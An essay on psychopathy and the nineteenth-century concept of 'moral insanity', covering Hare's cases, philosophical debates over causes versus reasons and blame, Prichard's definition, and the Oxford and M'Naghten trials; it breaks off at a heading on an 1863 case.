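# Moral insanity and psychopathy: how capable people can disregard morality, and whether to explain it by causes or by reasons

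## What it means for a capable agent to disregard morality

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness, lack of remorse and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial conduct. People with it do not usually have delusions, and most do as well as anyone else on intelligence tests. Doctors have puzzled over patients roughly like this for more than two centuries. In the 1830s the English physician James Cowles Prichard used the name "moral insanity" for a disorder of feelings and conduct that left reasoning intact, though historians dispute how closely his patients resemble people who get the modern diagnosis. Somebody has to decide whether such a person belongs in a hospital or a prison. There is also the philosophical question of whether to explain what he does by a defect in him or by his failure to act on reasons that he had.

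Robert Hare, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia who devised the most common test for psychopathy, describes a robbery in *Without Conscience* (1993). A man walking to a party decided to buy a case of beer, then realised that he had left his wallet at home, six or seven blocks back. He did not want to walk back, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood, robbed the nearest petrol station and seriously injured the attendant. Hare heard the story from the man himself and uses it to illustrate impulsiveness. He does not report what the man thought about the attendant, before or afterwards, so the case fits several quite different accounts of what was wrong with him.

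The man had scored high on Hare's checklist. Its current form, the PCL-R, gives up to 40 points for 20 traits and habits, and researchers usually set the threshold for psychopathy at 30. Psychiatric Times' *Psychopathy and Antisocial Personality Disorder* gives averages of about 22 for offenders and 5 for people who are not criminals. The threshold is a convention, since psychopathy is a continuum, as the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong points out in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, and a man who scores 29 differs little from one who scores 31. Unlike the bloodthirsty psychopaths in films, most psychopaths are not especially sadistic, though many are dangerous, according to the philosopher Monique Wonderly in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*.

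### Four abilities that usually go together

In most adults, skill at getting what they want goes with knowledge of the rules, some concern for what the rules protect, and self-control. Because these four traits rarely occur separately, people easily treat them as a single trait, being a rational adult.

Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing effective means to one's own ends. The man had at least some of it. He wanted beer money, saw where he could get it, found a weapon and used it. How much he had is less clear, because a short walk would have got him the beer with no risk of prison. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett, whose reading Wonderly reports, counts violence of this kind as a grossly disproportionate means to an immediate end. In a later work with Steve Matthews, she calls this robbery stupid as well as immoral. The verdict depends partly on the time span considered, since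 the robbery made crude sense as a plan for the next ten minutes but was a terrible plan for the next ten years. Philosophers also use a wider term, practical reason, which Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, define as the capacity to settle by reflection what one is to do. This includes judging whether an end is worth having, and someone could be hopeless at that while being clever about means.

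It is easier to grant that the man knew the rules. He presumably knew that robbery and assault are crimes and that other people think them wrong. Hare holds that psychopaths in general know the rules and follow the ones they choose to follow. But a person can know a rule without seeing any reason to follow it, as someone can know every dietary law of a religion he does not share and see no reason in them to avoid any food.

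Concern for others would fill that gap. The rule against robbing petrol stations protects, among other things, the attendant from injury. Hare's list of reasons people follow rules, apart from fear of punishment, includes an estimate of the odds of getting caught and a capacity to be moved by the feelings, rights and well-being of others. Estimating the odds doesn't require caring about anybody. A person with ordinary concern, though, would be unlikely even to compare the attendant's injuries with a walk of seven blocks.

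Self-control, finally, is the ability to put off or hold back a desire for the sake of something one considers more important, including one's own later interests. A patient swindler needs plenty of it, so it is not in itself a moral ability. Another of Hare's subjects saw a couple admiring a sailboat that was for sale, posed as its owner, spent an hour aboard with them, negotiated terms, arranged to meet at the bank the next day and left with a $1,500 deposit. He waited, and he knew what would convince his victims. As far as anyone can tell, the man with the piece of wood did nothing so careful. If both men lacked the same thing, it was most likely concern.

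The division is not exact. Wonderly divides the abilities behind practical reason differently, into cognitive skill, emotion, reflection on one's own desires and the capacity to value things, and she argues that they depend on one another. Emotions can help a person notice a reason. If that is right, a lack of feeling may appear as a lack of understanding.

### Four descriptions of the robbery

The man may not have understood why the robbery was wrong. He may have known the rule against robbery much as drivers know a parking restriction, as something that brings trouble if broken, without understanding that hurting the attendant was bad whether or not the police got involved. Some of Hare's interviews seem to fit this explanation. One bank robber had noticed that tellers shook or became tongue-tied, and that one had vomited over the money, but he could not see why. When asked how he would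 feel if someone pointed a gun at him, he talked about what he would do, not how he would feel.

To support this description of the petrol-station robber, one would want evidence of mistakes he had nothing to gain from making. For example, he might explain the wrongness of hitting people purely by the penalty, or misread a frightened face even when paid to read it correctly. The incentive matters because lying is one of the traits on the checklist, so he could recite a right answer without understanding it or give a wrong one in the hope of leniency. It is also unclear what counts as understanding. Sinnott-Armstrong explains that many insanity laws distinguish knowing that society prohibits an act from appreciating that the act is wrong, but neither statutes nor case law defines appreciation very clearly.

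The robber may instead have understood well enough and not cared. In that case he would do well on all those tests. He could predict the attendant's pain and even use it, since a threat works better when the robber knows what his victim fears. In *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, the philosopher Jim Baxter imagines someone like this, who considers other people thoroughly unimportant and sees them only as obstacles or tools. The evidence for such indifference is in what changes the man's choice. He would go ahead even if the attendant were likely to be hurt more badly, as long as his own risk stayed the same, but he would walk home for his wallet if a police car were parked by the pumps. Afterwards he might regret going to prison, but not what he did to the attendant.

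Telling ignorance from indifference is hard even in the laboratory. Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators gave prisoners a priming task, which measures whether a word such as "murder" triggers a negative reaction in under a second, too fast for deliberate control. Prisoners low in psychopathy showed the expected negative reaction. Those high in psychopathy reacted much more weakly to moral wrongs, or not at all, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things with no moral content. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them. He may be right, and the result would be difficult to fake, but a man who understood that murder is wrong and did not care might also show no reaction to the word. The task looks better suited to ruling out someone who cares about morality as much as other people do but fails to control himself.

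The man might instead have cared about the attendant but been unable to stop himself. If so, we would expect signs of a struggle, such as hesitation, distress afterwards, or efforts at other times to avoid temptation. The most telling sign would be that he did the same thing with the police looking on. Hare writes that psychopaths have weak inhibitory controls, and a page later that their outbursts are not out of control at all, quoting an inmate who said, "I decide how much I want to hurt the guy." These claims seem to conflict, but they can both be true if such people are quick to start and calm once they have started. Still, a person can act on an impulse he could have resisted, and a man who never tried to hold back is not an example of failed self-restraint. Stephen Morse, who writes on law and psychology, warned in a 1994 article that forensic clinicians understand and assess this kind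 of excuse far less well than they tend to assume, and argued that most such cases are better treated as problems of rationality. Nothing in the two sentences about the petrol station suggests that the man cared about the attendant but could not stop himself.

On the remaining description, the robber took the attendant's safety into account and judged that his own ends mattered more. In the extreme version, which Wonderly quotes from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a rational creature can understand that an act will injure others and judge that this is no reason at all against doing it. A person can state a judgement, defend it and apply it to the next case. Evidence that the robber made one would therefore include whether he would rank things the same way next week, and whether he would accept the ranking if he were the attendant. An ex-convict whom doctors had once diagnosed as a psychopath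 went through the psychopathy checklist for Hare and defended one item after another. He said that empathy toward an enemy was weakness, that everyone manipulates to some degree, and that impulsiveness was living in the now, though he had nothing to say about lack of remorse. He has something like a position, but the robber may have had none. According to Hare, psychopaths seldom spend long weighing a course of action, and they commonly explain that they acted because they felt like it.

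This leaves open whether indifference and judgement are different things. One could argue that a man who clubs another man for beer money has thereby judged that the other man does not count, even if he never thought about it. One could also argue that he has made this judgement only if the question at least briefly occurred to him. No experiment will settle this disagreement, because it is about what a judgement is.

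People with the diagnosis also do not all fit one description. The checklist adds up scores for 20 items, some about callousness and others about impulsiveness. Each is worth at most two points, so a person can reach the threshold of 30 with zero on any five items. One man who meets it may plan carefully and feel nothing for his victims, while another acts on impulse. A high score makes it more likely that the petrol-station robber lacked concern, but it does not show whether he also lacked understanding or self-control.

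### Causes and reasons

The four descriptions are relevant to two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation identifies what produced the conduct, such as a brain injury, heredity or a violent upbringing. A normative explanation identifies the reasons the agent had, saw or ignored, and it allows for praise and blame.

"Reason" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates motivating reasons, for which a person acts, from normative reasons, which favour an act. The man's motivating reason was that he wanted beer and did not want to walk. The attendant's safety was a normative reason against the robbery, and most people would think it was one even if he did not recognise it. Sinnott-Armstrong does not think that psychopaths are fit targets for blame, but he agrees that the intense pain an act would cause counts against doing it, even for a psychopath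 who says it doesn't.

Blaming him for ignoring that reason presupposes that he could have seen the attendant's safety as counting against the robbery and acted accordingly. Suppose researchers found a defect that explained what he did, such as an inability since infancy to register distress in other people. If the defect explains the robbery because it took away his ability to respond to the attendant, then he lacked the ability that blaming him presupposes, and the better the causal explanation gets, the weaker the case for blame becomes. His complete indifference is much of what makes the robbery so repellent, but it is also the symptom of the defect, so it seems both to condemn and to excuse him. Strangely, a man who felt some concern and pushed it aside would be more to blame than a man who felt nothing.

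The usual reply is that the two explanations answer different questions and need not compete. We can ask how the robbery came about, and we can also ask what counted against it and whether the man was able to respond to that. Suppose another man forgets his wallet and walks home to fetch it. His behaviour has causes too, perhaps patient parents and a calm temperament, but few people would deny him all credit because of them. Morse argues the same about the law, where he says causation is not compulsion and does not excuse by itself. If it did, it would excuse everyone whose conduct has causes.

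The reply depends on the assumption that people can be responsible for choices whose causes lie outside their control. Philosophers who reject this will say that the man who trudged home deserves no credit either. Even if the assumption is right, the reply shows only that a cause need not excuse, and this particular cause still might. Morse himself, in *Psychopathy and Criminal Responsibility* (2008), argues that severe psychopaths lack moral rationality and that the law should excuse them for crimes that violate the moral rights of others. This is consistent with the reply because, on his account, the excuse comes from the missing ability, and a man who lacked it for no discoverable reason would have the same excuse.

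The dispute about the robber is over which abilities he lacked and which of those blame requires. Wonderly describes the disagreement on the second question. Scanlon thinks a general ability to judge reasons may be enough, so the robber is open to moral criticism if he understood that the wood would hurt the attendant and could judge that this did not matter. Gary Watson, another philosopher of responsibility, thinks blame requires competence with moral reasons in particular. If the robber could hear "don't hurt me" only as pressure, to yield to or ignore as it suited him, Watson thinks resentment toward him is misplaced.

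## 1786 to 1842: doctors describe an insanity that leaves reason intact

In the eighteenth century most British doctors, and the courts, took their idea of madness from the philosopher John Locke, who held that the insane reason correctly from false premises. John Conolly, an English doctor who wrote on the signs of insanity in 1830, gave the example of a man who believes that his legs are made of butter. If this man refuses to sit near the fire, he is reasoning correctly from a false belief about his legs. On this view insanity requires a delusion, so a doctor checking for insanity should look for a false belief that no argument will change.

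By the early nineteenth century doctors were reporting more and more patients in whom they could find no such belief. *J C Prichard's Concept of Moral Insanity* (Augstein 1996) describes people who were deeply sullen, furious or shameless without any apparent purpose, and others who had lost their affection for their families or the ordinary sense of self-preservation. Anyone who kept to Locke's theory had to say that these people either had an undiscovered delusion or were sane and behaving badly. Several doctors proposed instead that a person could be insane without believing anything false.

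### Rush, Pinel and Esquirol

The physician Benjamin Rush made an early proposal of this kind in a lecture in Philadelphia on 27 February 1786. The lecture, published as *An oration, delivered before the American Philosophical Society*, was about how physical causes influence the moral faculty, the power to tell right from wrong. In the version reprinted in *Medical Inquiries and Observations, Vol. 2*, Rush argues that climate, diet and the state of the body can shape a person's moral character. The philosopher David Sackris reports in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that Rush used the word "anomia" for an inability to tell right from wrong in someone whose other abilities are sound. Rush's example was a man named Servin, a prodigy in science and art who neither understood nor appreciated laws and moral norms. Someone that clever could surely have learned what the law forbade, so Servin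 presumably lacked any sense of why it mattered.

Scholars disagree about how close Rush came to the later diagnosis. Sackris counts Rush's anomia among the earliest theories of psychopathy. Augstein thinks Rush had little in common with Prichard, because Rush treated a perverted moral sense as a result of madness, while Prichard treated it as the madness itself.

In 1801 the French physician Philippe Pinel described violent patients with *manie sans délire*, or mania without delusion. *Moral insanity and psychological disorder* (Jones, 2017) treats this description as the root of the French work on insanity and crime. Pinel wrote of "sanguinary fury, with a blind propensity to acts of violence", in people whose understanding showed no change. They had no delusions before or after their fits either. This counts against Locke's theory, because a false belief that drove the attacks would probably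 leave some trace in the calm periods. It doesn't quite refute the theory, since the belief might come and go with the fit.

Pinel's pupil Jean-Étienne Esquirol developed the idea of monomania, an insanity confined to a narrow part of mental life. In the form closest to Locke, the patient has one fixed delusion and thinks normally about nearly everything else. Esquirol's school also applied the term to people who committed terrible acts because of some hidden belief or impulse but otherwise seemed normal. In 1825, for example, a 26-year-old woman named Henriette Cornier cut off the head of a 19-month-old girl she knew, with no motive anyone could discover, and leading French doctors argued in public about her sanity. In such cases the act may be the only sign of the disease, which makes the diagnosis circular, because the doctor explains the act by a disease inferred from the act itself.

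### A mind made of separate powers

All these proposals assume that one part of a mind can go wrong while the rest keeps working. Faculty psychology, the theory that the mind consists of distinct powers, made this easy to believe. Thomas Reid and Dugald Stewart, Scottish philosophers whose work Prichard got to know as a student in Edinburgh, taught that people are born with powers such as understanding, natural affection and a moral sense. If these powers are separate, a man could lose his affection for his children and still do his accounts, much as he could go deaf and still see.

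Moral treatment rested on the same assumption. This new asylum regime replaced bleeding and physical punishment with pleasant surroundings and respectful conversation. Jones explains that its supporters thought that if they could reach a sane part of the patient's mind, sanity might spread from there.

Phrenologists had a list of faculties too. Franz Joseph Gall and Johann Caspar Spurzheim assigned each one to its own organ in the brain, and claimed that a well-developed organ showed as a bump on the skull. Phrenologists could easily explain an insanity of the feelings as a fault in one organ. Prichard detested phrenology, so it must have annoyed him when an anonymous writer in the *Lancet* invited him to confess that nearly everything newly understood about moral insanity had been learned since Gall's great work on the brain.

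Faculty psychology made it possible to conceive of a partial insanity. Evidence that it existed had to come from patients, because giving two mental powers different names does not show that they can fail separately.

### Prichard's definition, clause by clause

James Cowles Prichard practised in Bristol, where he treated both pauper lunatics and wealthier patients. He introduced moral insanity in an 1833 article in *The Cyclopaedia of Practical Medicine*, which he expanded into *A Treatise on Insanity* in 1835. The *Treatise* divides insanity into moral insanity and three forms that affect the intellect: monomania, raving mania, and incoherence, which Prichard also called dementia.

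Prichard defined moral insanity as madness consisting in "a morbid perversion" of certain feelings and habits. "Morbid" means that the condition is a disease, and "perversion" suggests that the patient used to be different. Elsewhere in the book, Prichard writes of a "change in the moral character of the individual" and of an aversion to relatives and friends "formerly beloved". Somebody who had been callous since childhood would fit this description badly, because he never had the affections he is supposed to have lost.

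Prichard then says that the disease perverts the natural "feelings, affections, inclinations, temper, habits, moral dispositions, and natural impulses". Of these, only the moral dispositions seem to concern ethics. A man whose temper had soured could fit the definition without being cruel or wronging anyone.

The patient must also be "without any remarkable disorder or defect of the intellect". The word "remarkable" leaves room for some disorder. Prichard acknowledged this in a book on insanity and the law, which an unsigned review in *Bibliographical Notices* (1842) quotes. He wrote that these patients' intellects "may be termed unsound" in one sense, because strong feelings govern how they think. He added that strong feelings also lead sane people into error.

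The definition ends "and particularly without any insane illusion or hallucination". Prichard breaks with Locke here, since doctors and courts had been looking for a delusion.

In another passage, which Jones quotes, Prichard says that "the power of self government is lost or greatly impaired". The patient can talk on any subject "with great shrewdness and volubility" but cannot conduct himself decently in the business of life. This sounds like a failure of self-control, while the definition sounds like a failure of concern. One can occur without the other, as the case of the petrol-station robber showed, but Prichard did not distinguish them. On his account, a man who no longer loves his wife and a man who loves her but cannot stop shouting at her might both be morally insane.

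### The gentleman who advertised land he could not sell

Prichard collected cases from colleagues. One from John Addington Symonds, another Bristol doctor, shows how the definition worked in practice. Symonds described a gentleman who had become fickle, suspicious and irascible, spent recklessly and could not settle on a plan. After a severe concussion he behaved more extravagantly than ever. He advertised property for sale though he knew it was entailed, meaning it had to pass to his heirs and he had no right to sell it. When a relative's death raised his income a little, he began great alterations to his house, then walked out before the work was finished. He left his family and a large household in the care of his son, a youth who could pay the bills only by collecting the rents under a power of attorney.

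Symonds looked for a delusion but found none. The man believed nothing that was impossible or went against general opinion. Symonds still judged the man's "feelings, habits, and motives" to be morbid and signed the certificate of insanity.

Symonds must have judged the gentleman ill from several signs together, since no single act would have been enough. The gentleman offered for sale something he had no right to sell, but so did Hare's swindler with the sailboat, and nobody would call the swindler ill for that alone. The swindler made money by it, though, whereas the gentleman was ruining himself and his family. He had also changed in several parts of his life at once, and almost everyone who met him noticed something odd. Nor did his reasons fully account for what he did. A small inheritance is some reason to improve a house, but hardly a reason to rebuild it on a grand scale and then leave.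 Symonds seems to have inferred a cause for the behavior that the man's reasons couldn't explain.

The concussion, which looks like the most medical part of the evidence, may have made the man worse, but it does not explain how the trouble began. If he behaved more extravagantly than ever afterwards, he must have been extravagant before. Symonds also mentioned the man's debts and the damage to property in which he had only a life interest, and said that it had become very desirable to restrain him. The debts and damage were a good reason to act, but they were not evidence of a disease, since a healthy spendthrift could have caused them too.

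By 1842 Prichard was stating the test more carefully. He wrote that moral insanity is easy to recognise only when it follows an illness that has plainly affected the brain, such as a slight attack of paralysis, and when it leaves the person strikingly different from before. Both conditions concern the patient's history, so a doctor had to rely on friends and relatives. A doctor who met the gentleman for a single afternoon might have noticed only that he was talkative and had many plans.

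### Two senses of "moral"

In Prichard's time "moral" could mean emotional or psychological, as well as concerned with right and wrong. Losing a fortune, for example, could be a moral cause of insanity, as opposed to a physical one. In the first sense, moral insanity is insanity of the feelings. Some historians have said that Prichard meant only this, while others have taken him to mean a disease of the conscience. Augstein thinks both are partly right, because Prichard believed that a patient's feelings and morals went wrong together.

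The category was so broad because "moral" was meant in its emotional sense. Prichard wrote that there might be as many varieties of moral insanity as of feeling in the human mind. The ten features he listed in 1840 included talkativeness, extravagant purchases, melancholy, excitement alternating with depression, and "perfect selfishness". Some patients were merely livelier and more sociable than they used to be. Affectionate husbands became debauched and truthful men became liars, but other patients were so generous that they would ruin themselves by giving presents.

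Moral insanity included low mood as well as selfishness. The *Medico-Chirurgical Review*, in its notice of *A Treatise on Insanity, and Other Disorders of the Mind* (1835), described gloom as a prominent feature of many cases. Some of these patients grieved bitterly that they could no longer carry out their duties. They felt prompted to suicide despite their horror of it, and were afraid to be alone. Such people often recovered. They were not callous, and seem to have been overly conscientious.

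Violence was not typical of moral insanity. Prichard at first linked his category to Pinel's furious madness without delusion, but Esquirol objected that the two were quite distinct, and Prichard came to agree. In his 1842 book, he put violent impulses in a separate chapter and called them "instinctive madness".

### Why Prichard changed his mind

In a book of 1822, thirteen years before the *Treatise*, Prichard had denied that such a disease was possible. He traced all madness to faults in the nervous system, which he believed supplied an immaterial mind with information. The mind might mistake a daydream for a memory and reason from it to a wrong conclusion, but the mind itself was "in no wise involved in the calamity". This was roughly Locke's theory with some physiology added. It implied that illness could not affect the feelings, since they belonged to the mind as much as reason did.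 By 1835 Prichard thought illness could affect them, and he called Locke's theory "by far too limited".

Augstein argues that Prichard's aim stayed the same while the evidence changed. Prichard was a devout man, raised as a Quaker, who became an Anglican in 1810, and in both books he wanted to defend the soul against people who reduced it to the brain. During the 1820s more and more anatomists attributed insanity to damage in particular parts of the brain, which made it hard to maintain that mental life was independent of the brain. A group of German doctors around Christian Friedrich Nasse offered a solution by arguing that disorders of emotion begin in the heart, liver, stomach or bowels. If they were right, such disorders would prove nothing about organs in the brain. Prichard also held that one faculty, judgement, was not subject to physical causes, and he saw it as the link between the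 human mind and God.

How much he owed to these doctors is uncertain. His footnotes show that he read them, especially Maximilian Jacobi, but in 1835 he called Jacobi's classification "extreme", and he did not fully acknowledge the kinship between their ideas until 1844. He was confident that patients with moral insanity had a disease, but he could not say where it was. In the *Treatise* he still thought that the brain played some part, though he admitted that brain disease was more doubtful in moral insanity than in any other form of insanity.

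Jacobi had no such doubts about looking for causes in the body, and he mocked Pinel for asking patients whether they had suffered distress or misfortune. "Who has not experienced distress or misfortunes?" he wrote. He concluded that the explanation must lie in the patient's constitution, since almost everyone suffers misfortune and few people go mad. He overlooked the possibility that misfortune drives only susceptible people mad. Prichard thought that insanity needed both a predisposition and something to set it off.

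A case in his 1844 article shows what this approach could miss. A pious and affectionate lady became low-spirited, complained of pains in her abdomen and refused to eat. She had been devoted to others, but "now thought only of herself, and her complaints". Asylum staff got her to eat by constantly threatening to force her, and she later died. The post-mortem found ulcers and tubercles in her intestines, and Prichard concluded that her diseased bowels had caused her insanity. Augstein suggests more simply that the lady was in terrible pain and had good reason to refuse food. Prichard was so interested in what had caused her behaviour that he overlooked her reason for it, even though she had complained of the pain from the start.

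Prichard also treated her preoccupation with herself as a symptom, which fits Augstein's reading that moral insanity was partly his way of describing the selfishness of an age that was losing its religion. He quoted Esquirol's complaint about the "cold egotism" of modern France, and he saw "some foundation in truth" in the German psychiatrist Johann Heinroth's view that moral depravity was the essential cause of madness. Prichard thought that vice and a lack of mental discipline made insanity more common, so he could explain a man's disease by its causes and still blame him for bringing it on by living badly. His patients may still have been ill, but these views are a reason to check, case by case, whether he had found an illness or only conduct that he deplored.

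### Esquirol's objection

Prichard dedicated the *Treatise* to Esquirol and claimed that Esquirol, too, had recognised insanity without delusion. But in his last publication Esquirol insisted that every form of madness impairs the understanding, and that even in Prichard's *folie morale* the intelligence is more or less disturbed.

The case of Symonds's gentleman gives some support to this. He held no bizarre beliefs, but he advertised land he knew he could not sell and began building work he did not stay to finish. Either he could not work out where his plans would lead, or he could and it made no difference to him. It seems generous to call his intellect sound just because he believed nothing impossible. Prichard was impressed by how well such patients argued and by the ingenious reasons they gave for their eccentricities, but they were failing to make sensible plans, which is harder than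 defending a plan in conversation.

But Prichard had a good answer in his account of how delusions develop. An anxious man suffers some misfortune, becomes dejected and broods, though he can give no particular reason for his gloom. Eventually his imagination fixes on some trifling misdeed of his own, or he begins to see plots against him. He now has a delusion and counts as a monomaniac. But his illness started long before, and Prichard calls the delusion "only an accessory symptom". Prichard could therefore grant that insanity often affects the understanding eventually, while denying that it has to begin there. This reverses Locke's order, because the false belief grows out of the disordered feeling.

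The writer in the *Medico-Chirurgical Review* preferred the view of the French doctor Étienne-Jean Georget that the condition was a first stage, or "incubation", of madness, though he allowed that it might last for life. If it did, and never led to anything else, it would be hard to distinguish from a separate disease.

Prichard and Esquirol disagreed partly over what "a disordered understanding" means. If it means having delusions, Prichard had found patients whose understanding was intact. If it includes bad judgement about what to do, Esquirol was right almost by definition, but many sane people would also have a disordered understanding.

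### Illness, eccentricity and vice

The same reviewer complained that the definition applied to "nine-tenths of society", then raised the figure to ninety-nine in a hundred. He argued that nearly everyone sometimes suffers from a perverse temper while their intellect is in good order. But he granted that the patients Prichard described were much sicker than the definition suggested.

Prichard was less embarrassed by this than one might expect. He thought a disposition to madness was part of human nature, and in 1840 he wrote that eccentricity was without doubt allied to madness, or even a form of it. He suspected that several famous rulers had been mad, among them Christina of Sweden and Frederick the Great. Conolly tried to keep eccentricity and insanity apart because he worried that doctors would lock up people who were merely odd. He would have left even the man with the butter legs alone,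 as long as the man could get by.

In practice the two men agreed, because Prichard did not think everyone with the disease needed an asylum. He remarked that most morally insane people had property, and that it was often enough for someone else to manage it. He told jurors to ask whether a person's state of mind made him unfit to be at large and to look after himself and his property, not whether he met some abstract definition of insanity.

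The 1842 reviewer welcomed this advice but doubted that it solved the problem, which became more pressing once defence lawyers began to use the diagnosis in criminal trials. He wrote that no definition would ever exclude "the free agent of sane mind, but of loose principles". One man may squander his estate because an illness has changed him and another because he enjoys it, and both may defend their conduct equally well. Prichard could tell such men apart only by their pasts, which did not help with a man who had always behaved this way.

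## 1840 to 1882: moral insanity in the criminal courts

For most of English legal history, a court did not need a doctor to recognise a mad defendant. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, whom Jones quotes, required that the accused be "totally deprived of the use of reason", which neighbours and jurors could see for themselves. But if a man could be morally insane and still talk sensibly, pay his rent and plan a shooting, ordinary witnesses would miss the disease, and the court would need an expert to find it.

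Asylum doctors wanted to be those experts. They were "mad-doctors" of low standing who ran despised institutions, and Jones argues that taking part in famous criminal trials gave them a chance at the public recognition they lacked. English asylum doctors founded their professional association in 1841, between the first two trials described below. Their ambition is a reason to look closely at how they reached their opinions about the prisoners, though it doesn't show that those opinions were wrong. In court they also tended not to distinguish clearly between moral insanity, monomania and partial insanity.

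They had one useful precedent. In 1800 James Hadfield tried to assassinate George III at the Drury Lane theatre, and the prosecution argued that a man who planned a shooting must be sane. Hadfield's lawyer, Thomas Erskine, answered that defining insanity as a total loss of reason was unworkable, and that Hadfield had a delusion that he should kill the king. The jury acquitted him. Parliament then created a special verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity, which kept the prisoner locked up for as long as the Crown wished. So by 1840 a man who planned his crime could be insane in law, at least if he had a delusion.

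### Edward Oxford, 1840

On 10 June 1840 Edward Oxford, who was 18, fired two pistols at Queen Victoria as she rode in her carriage near Hyde Park. Nobody ever found a bullet, and Oxford always said he had loaded the pistols only with gunpowder, according to Royal Berkshire Archives' *Edward Oxford*. Searchers found the intricate rules of a military society called Young England in his lodgings. He had made up the society, its officers and their letters. The charge was treason, which carried the death penalty.

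John Conolly, a doctor, based his evidence on an interview with Oxford in Newgate prison. He told the court that Oxford showed "a singular insensibility as regards the affections" and an apparent inability to understand moral obligations. Oxford did not seem to care whether he was acquitted or executed. Another doctor, Chowne, testified that a propensity to act without an adequate motive was a recognised kind of insanity, which had been called moral insanity. Other witnesses described Oxford as eccentric.

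The opposing argument was that Oxford knew what he was doing. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity, and he was confined indefinitely. Three years later, the Queen made the opposing argument herself, complaining to the prime minister that everybody was convinced Oxford had been "perfectly conscious and aware" of his act.

Conolly borrowed some of Prichard's language, but the man he described does not fit Prichard's definition, which required an intellect with no remarkable defect. Conolly said that Oxford had "a total inability to reason" and compared him to imbeciles who set fire to buildings. Chowne's evidence was circular in the same way as the diagnosis of Henriette Cornier. Oxford may also have had a motive. He had invented an army for himself, and he may simply have wanted to be important.

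A second-hand story also suggests that Oxford understood punishment rather well. The physician Thomas Mayo heard it from a magistrate named Pownall and repeats it in *On the Moral Phenomena of Insanity and Eccentricity* (1861). Some time before the shooting, Oxford had come before Pownall for cruelty to some fowls and got off with a reprimand. When Pownall later met him in Bethlem, the London asylum, Oxford said he would not be there if Pownall had punished him then. Oxford may have learned a good deal in confinement, but the story is hard to reconcile with a total inability to reason.

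### Daniel M'Naghten, 1843

Daniel M'Naghten, a Scottish wood turner, shot Edward Drummond in the back in London on 20 January 1843, mistaking him for the prime minister, Sir Robert Peel. Drummond was Peel's private secretary. M'Naghten believed that Peel belonged to a system that was persecuting him, and that he could end the torment only by shooting Peel, according to UNC School of Government's *Would Daniel M'Naughten Have Satisfied the M'Naughten Test for Insanity?* That March, The Spectator reported that several prominent men, including a former Provost of Glasgow and a member of Parliament, had testified that M'Naghten asked them for protection from spies before the shooting, and that they had told his father he ought to be under restraint.

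The prosecution pointed out that M'Naghten had obtained weapons, chosen a victim, paid his rent and invoiced his customers. Edward Monro, whose family had run medical care at Bethlem for four generations, answered that he had known many lunatics who kept accounts with great accuracy. He had questioned M'Naghten in Newgate without taking his pulse, to avoid revealing that he was a physician, and he claimed that he could tell a real delusion from a feigned one by questioning alone. Forbes Winslow, who had recently published a book on the insanity plea, had not examined M'Naghten, but after listening to the witnesses at the trial he declared that he had "not the least doubt" of the prisoner's insanity.

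The Crown called no doctor to contradict them. When Chief Justice Tindal remarked that the medical evidence was all on one side, the Solicitor-General gave up the case, and the jury acquitted M'Naghten on the ground of insanity.

Jones calls this trial the high-water mark of moral insanity in the courts, but it was not a pure case, because M'Naghten had delusions. Even a strict follower of Locke could have called him mad. Monro told the court that a partial delusion could overcome a man's moral sense and self-control. In that account the false belief comes first, whereas Prichard had argued that disordered feeling does. The doctors won agreement that a man could have a delusion and still run a business well, but the question of whether a man without delusions could be insane did not come up.

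The public was furious anyway. *The Standard* complained that the mad-doctors had instructed the judge and jury, and that the judge had then returned the verdict under their direction. The magazine *Punch* printed a spoof advertisement (reproduced by the Bethlem Museum of the Mind) for an academy where Messrs Oxford and Macnaughten would teach young criminals to become monomaniacs for a guinea a lesson. Both men had in fact been locked up with no release date after their acquittals.

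### The M'Naghten rules

The House of Lords debated the verdict within days and then put five general questions about insanity to the judges, who answered on 19 June 1843. Eleven of the twelve agreed on a single set of answers. The twelfth, Mr Justice Maule, answered separately and would have preferred not to answer. He objected that the judges had heard no argument and had no case in front of them, and he feared that their answers would cause trouble when lawyers cited them in criminal trials.

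The most important answers are known as the M'Naghten rules, and the House of Lords' *M'Naghten's Case* gives them in full. Jurors must presume that the accused is sane unless the defence clearly proves that several things were true when he acted.

- He had a disease of the mind. The judges did not say what counts as one.
- The disease gave him a defect of reason. A man who reasons badly only because he is angry does not qualify.
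- Because of that defect, he either did not know "the nature and quality of the act he was doing" or did not know that it was wrong. Someone who strangles his brother in the belief that he is fighting off a snake does not know the nature of his act. Someone who knows he is killing his brother has to rely on the second possibility.

The judges added that a court should treat a person whose only disorder is a partial delusion as if his delusion were true. If he kills a man who he imagines is trying to kill him, he goes free, because self-defence would excuse him if the attack were real. If he imagines that a man has ruined his reputation and fortune, and kills him in revenge, he is punishable, because that harm would not excuse the killing even if it were real.

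M'Naghten himself might not have been acquitted under these rules. Even if spies really had been persecuting him, that would not obviously have justified shooting the prime minister. Jones thinks both M'Naghten and Oxford would have been hanged. But Tindal had given M'Naghten's jury almost the same test, whether he knew "that he was doing a wrong or wicked act", and they acquitted him. The doctors had testified that his delusion left him with no perception of right and wrong about this killing, and a jury that believed them could have acquitted him under the new rules too. The judges therefore probably changed the law less than the newspapers had hoped.

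The judges did make it harder for doctors to give evidence. They said that a doctor who had only sat through a trial could not, strictly, give his opinion on the prisoner's state of mind, because he would have to decide which witnesses to believe, and that was the jury's job. Winslow had given this kind of opinion at M'Naghten's trial. Maule would have allowed such evidence because courts had long admitted it, and he thought it had probably decided M'Naghten's case.

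The meaning of "wrong" was unclear from the start. In one answer the judges said that a man with a partial delusion is punishable if he knew he was breaking the law of the land. In another they warned against asking jurors only about the law, and spoke of an act that the accused was conscious "he ought not to do". *Towards a more just insanity defence* (2016) argues from this second answer, and from the way Tindal and Maule continued to direct juries, that the judges meant morally wrong. English appeal courts later decided that "wrong" means illegal. The choice could matter a great deal for someone who knows that murder is a crime but believes that his own was justified.

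On either reading, the test is about knowledge. The doctors had said that M'Naghten could not control himself, but the rules include nothing about self-control or concern for other people. A man could lack both and be fully responsible as long as he knew what he was doing and that it was wrong.

### George Victor Townley, 1863

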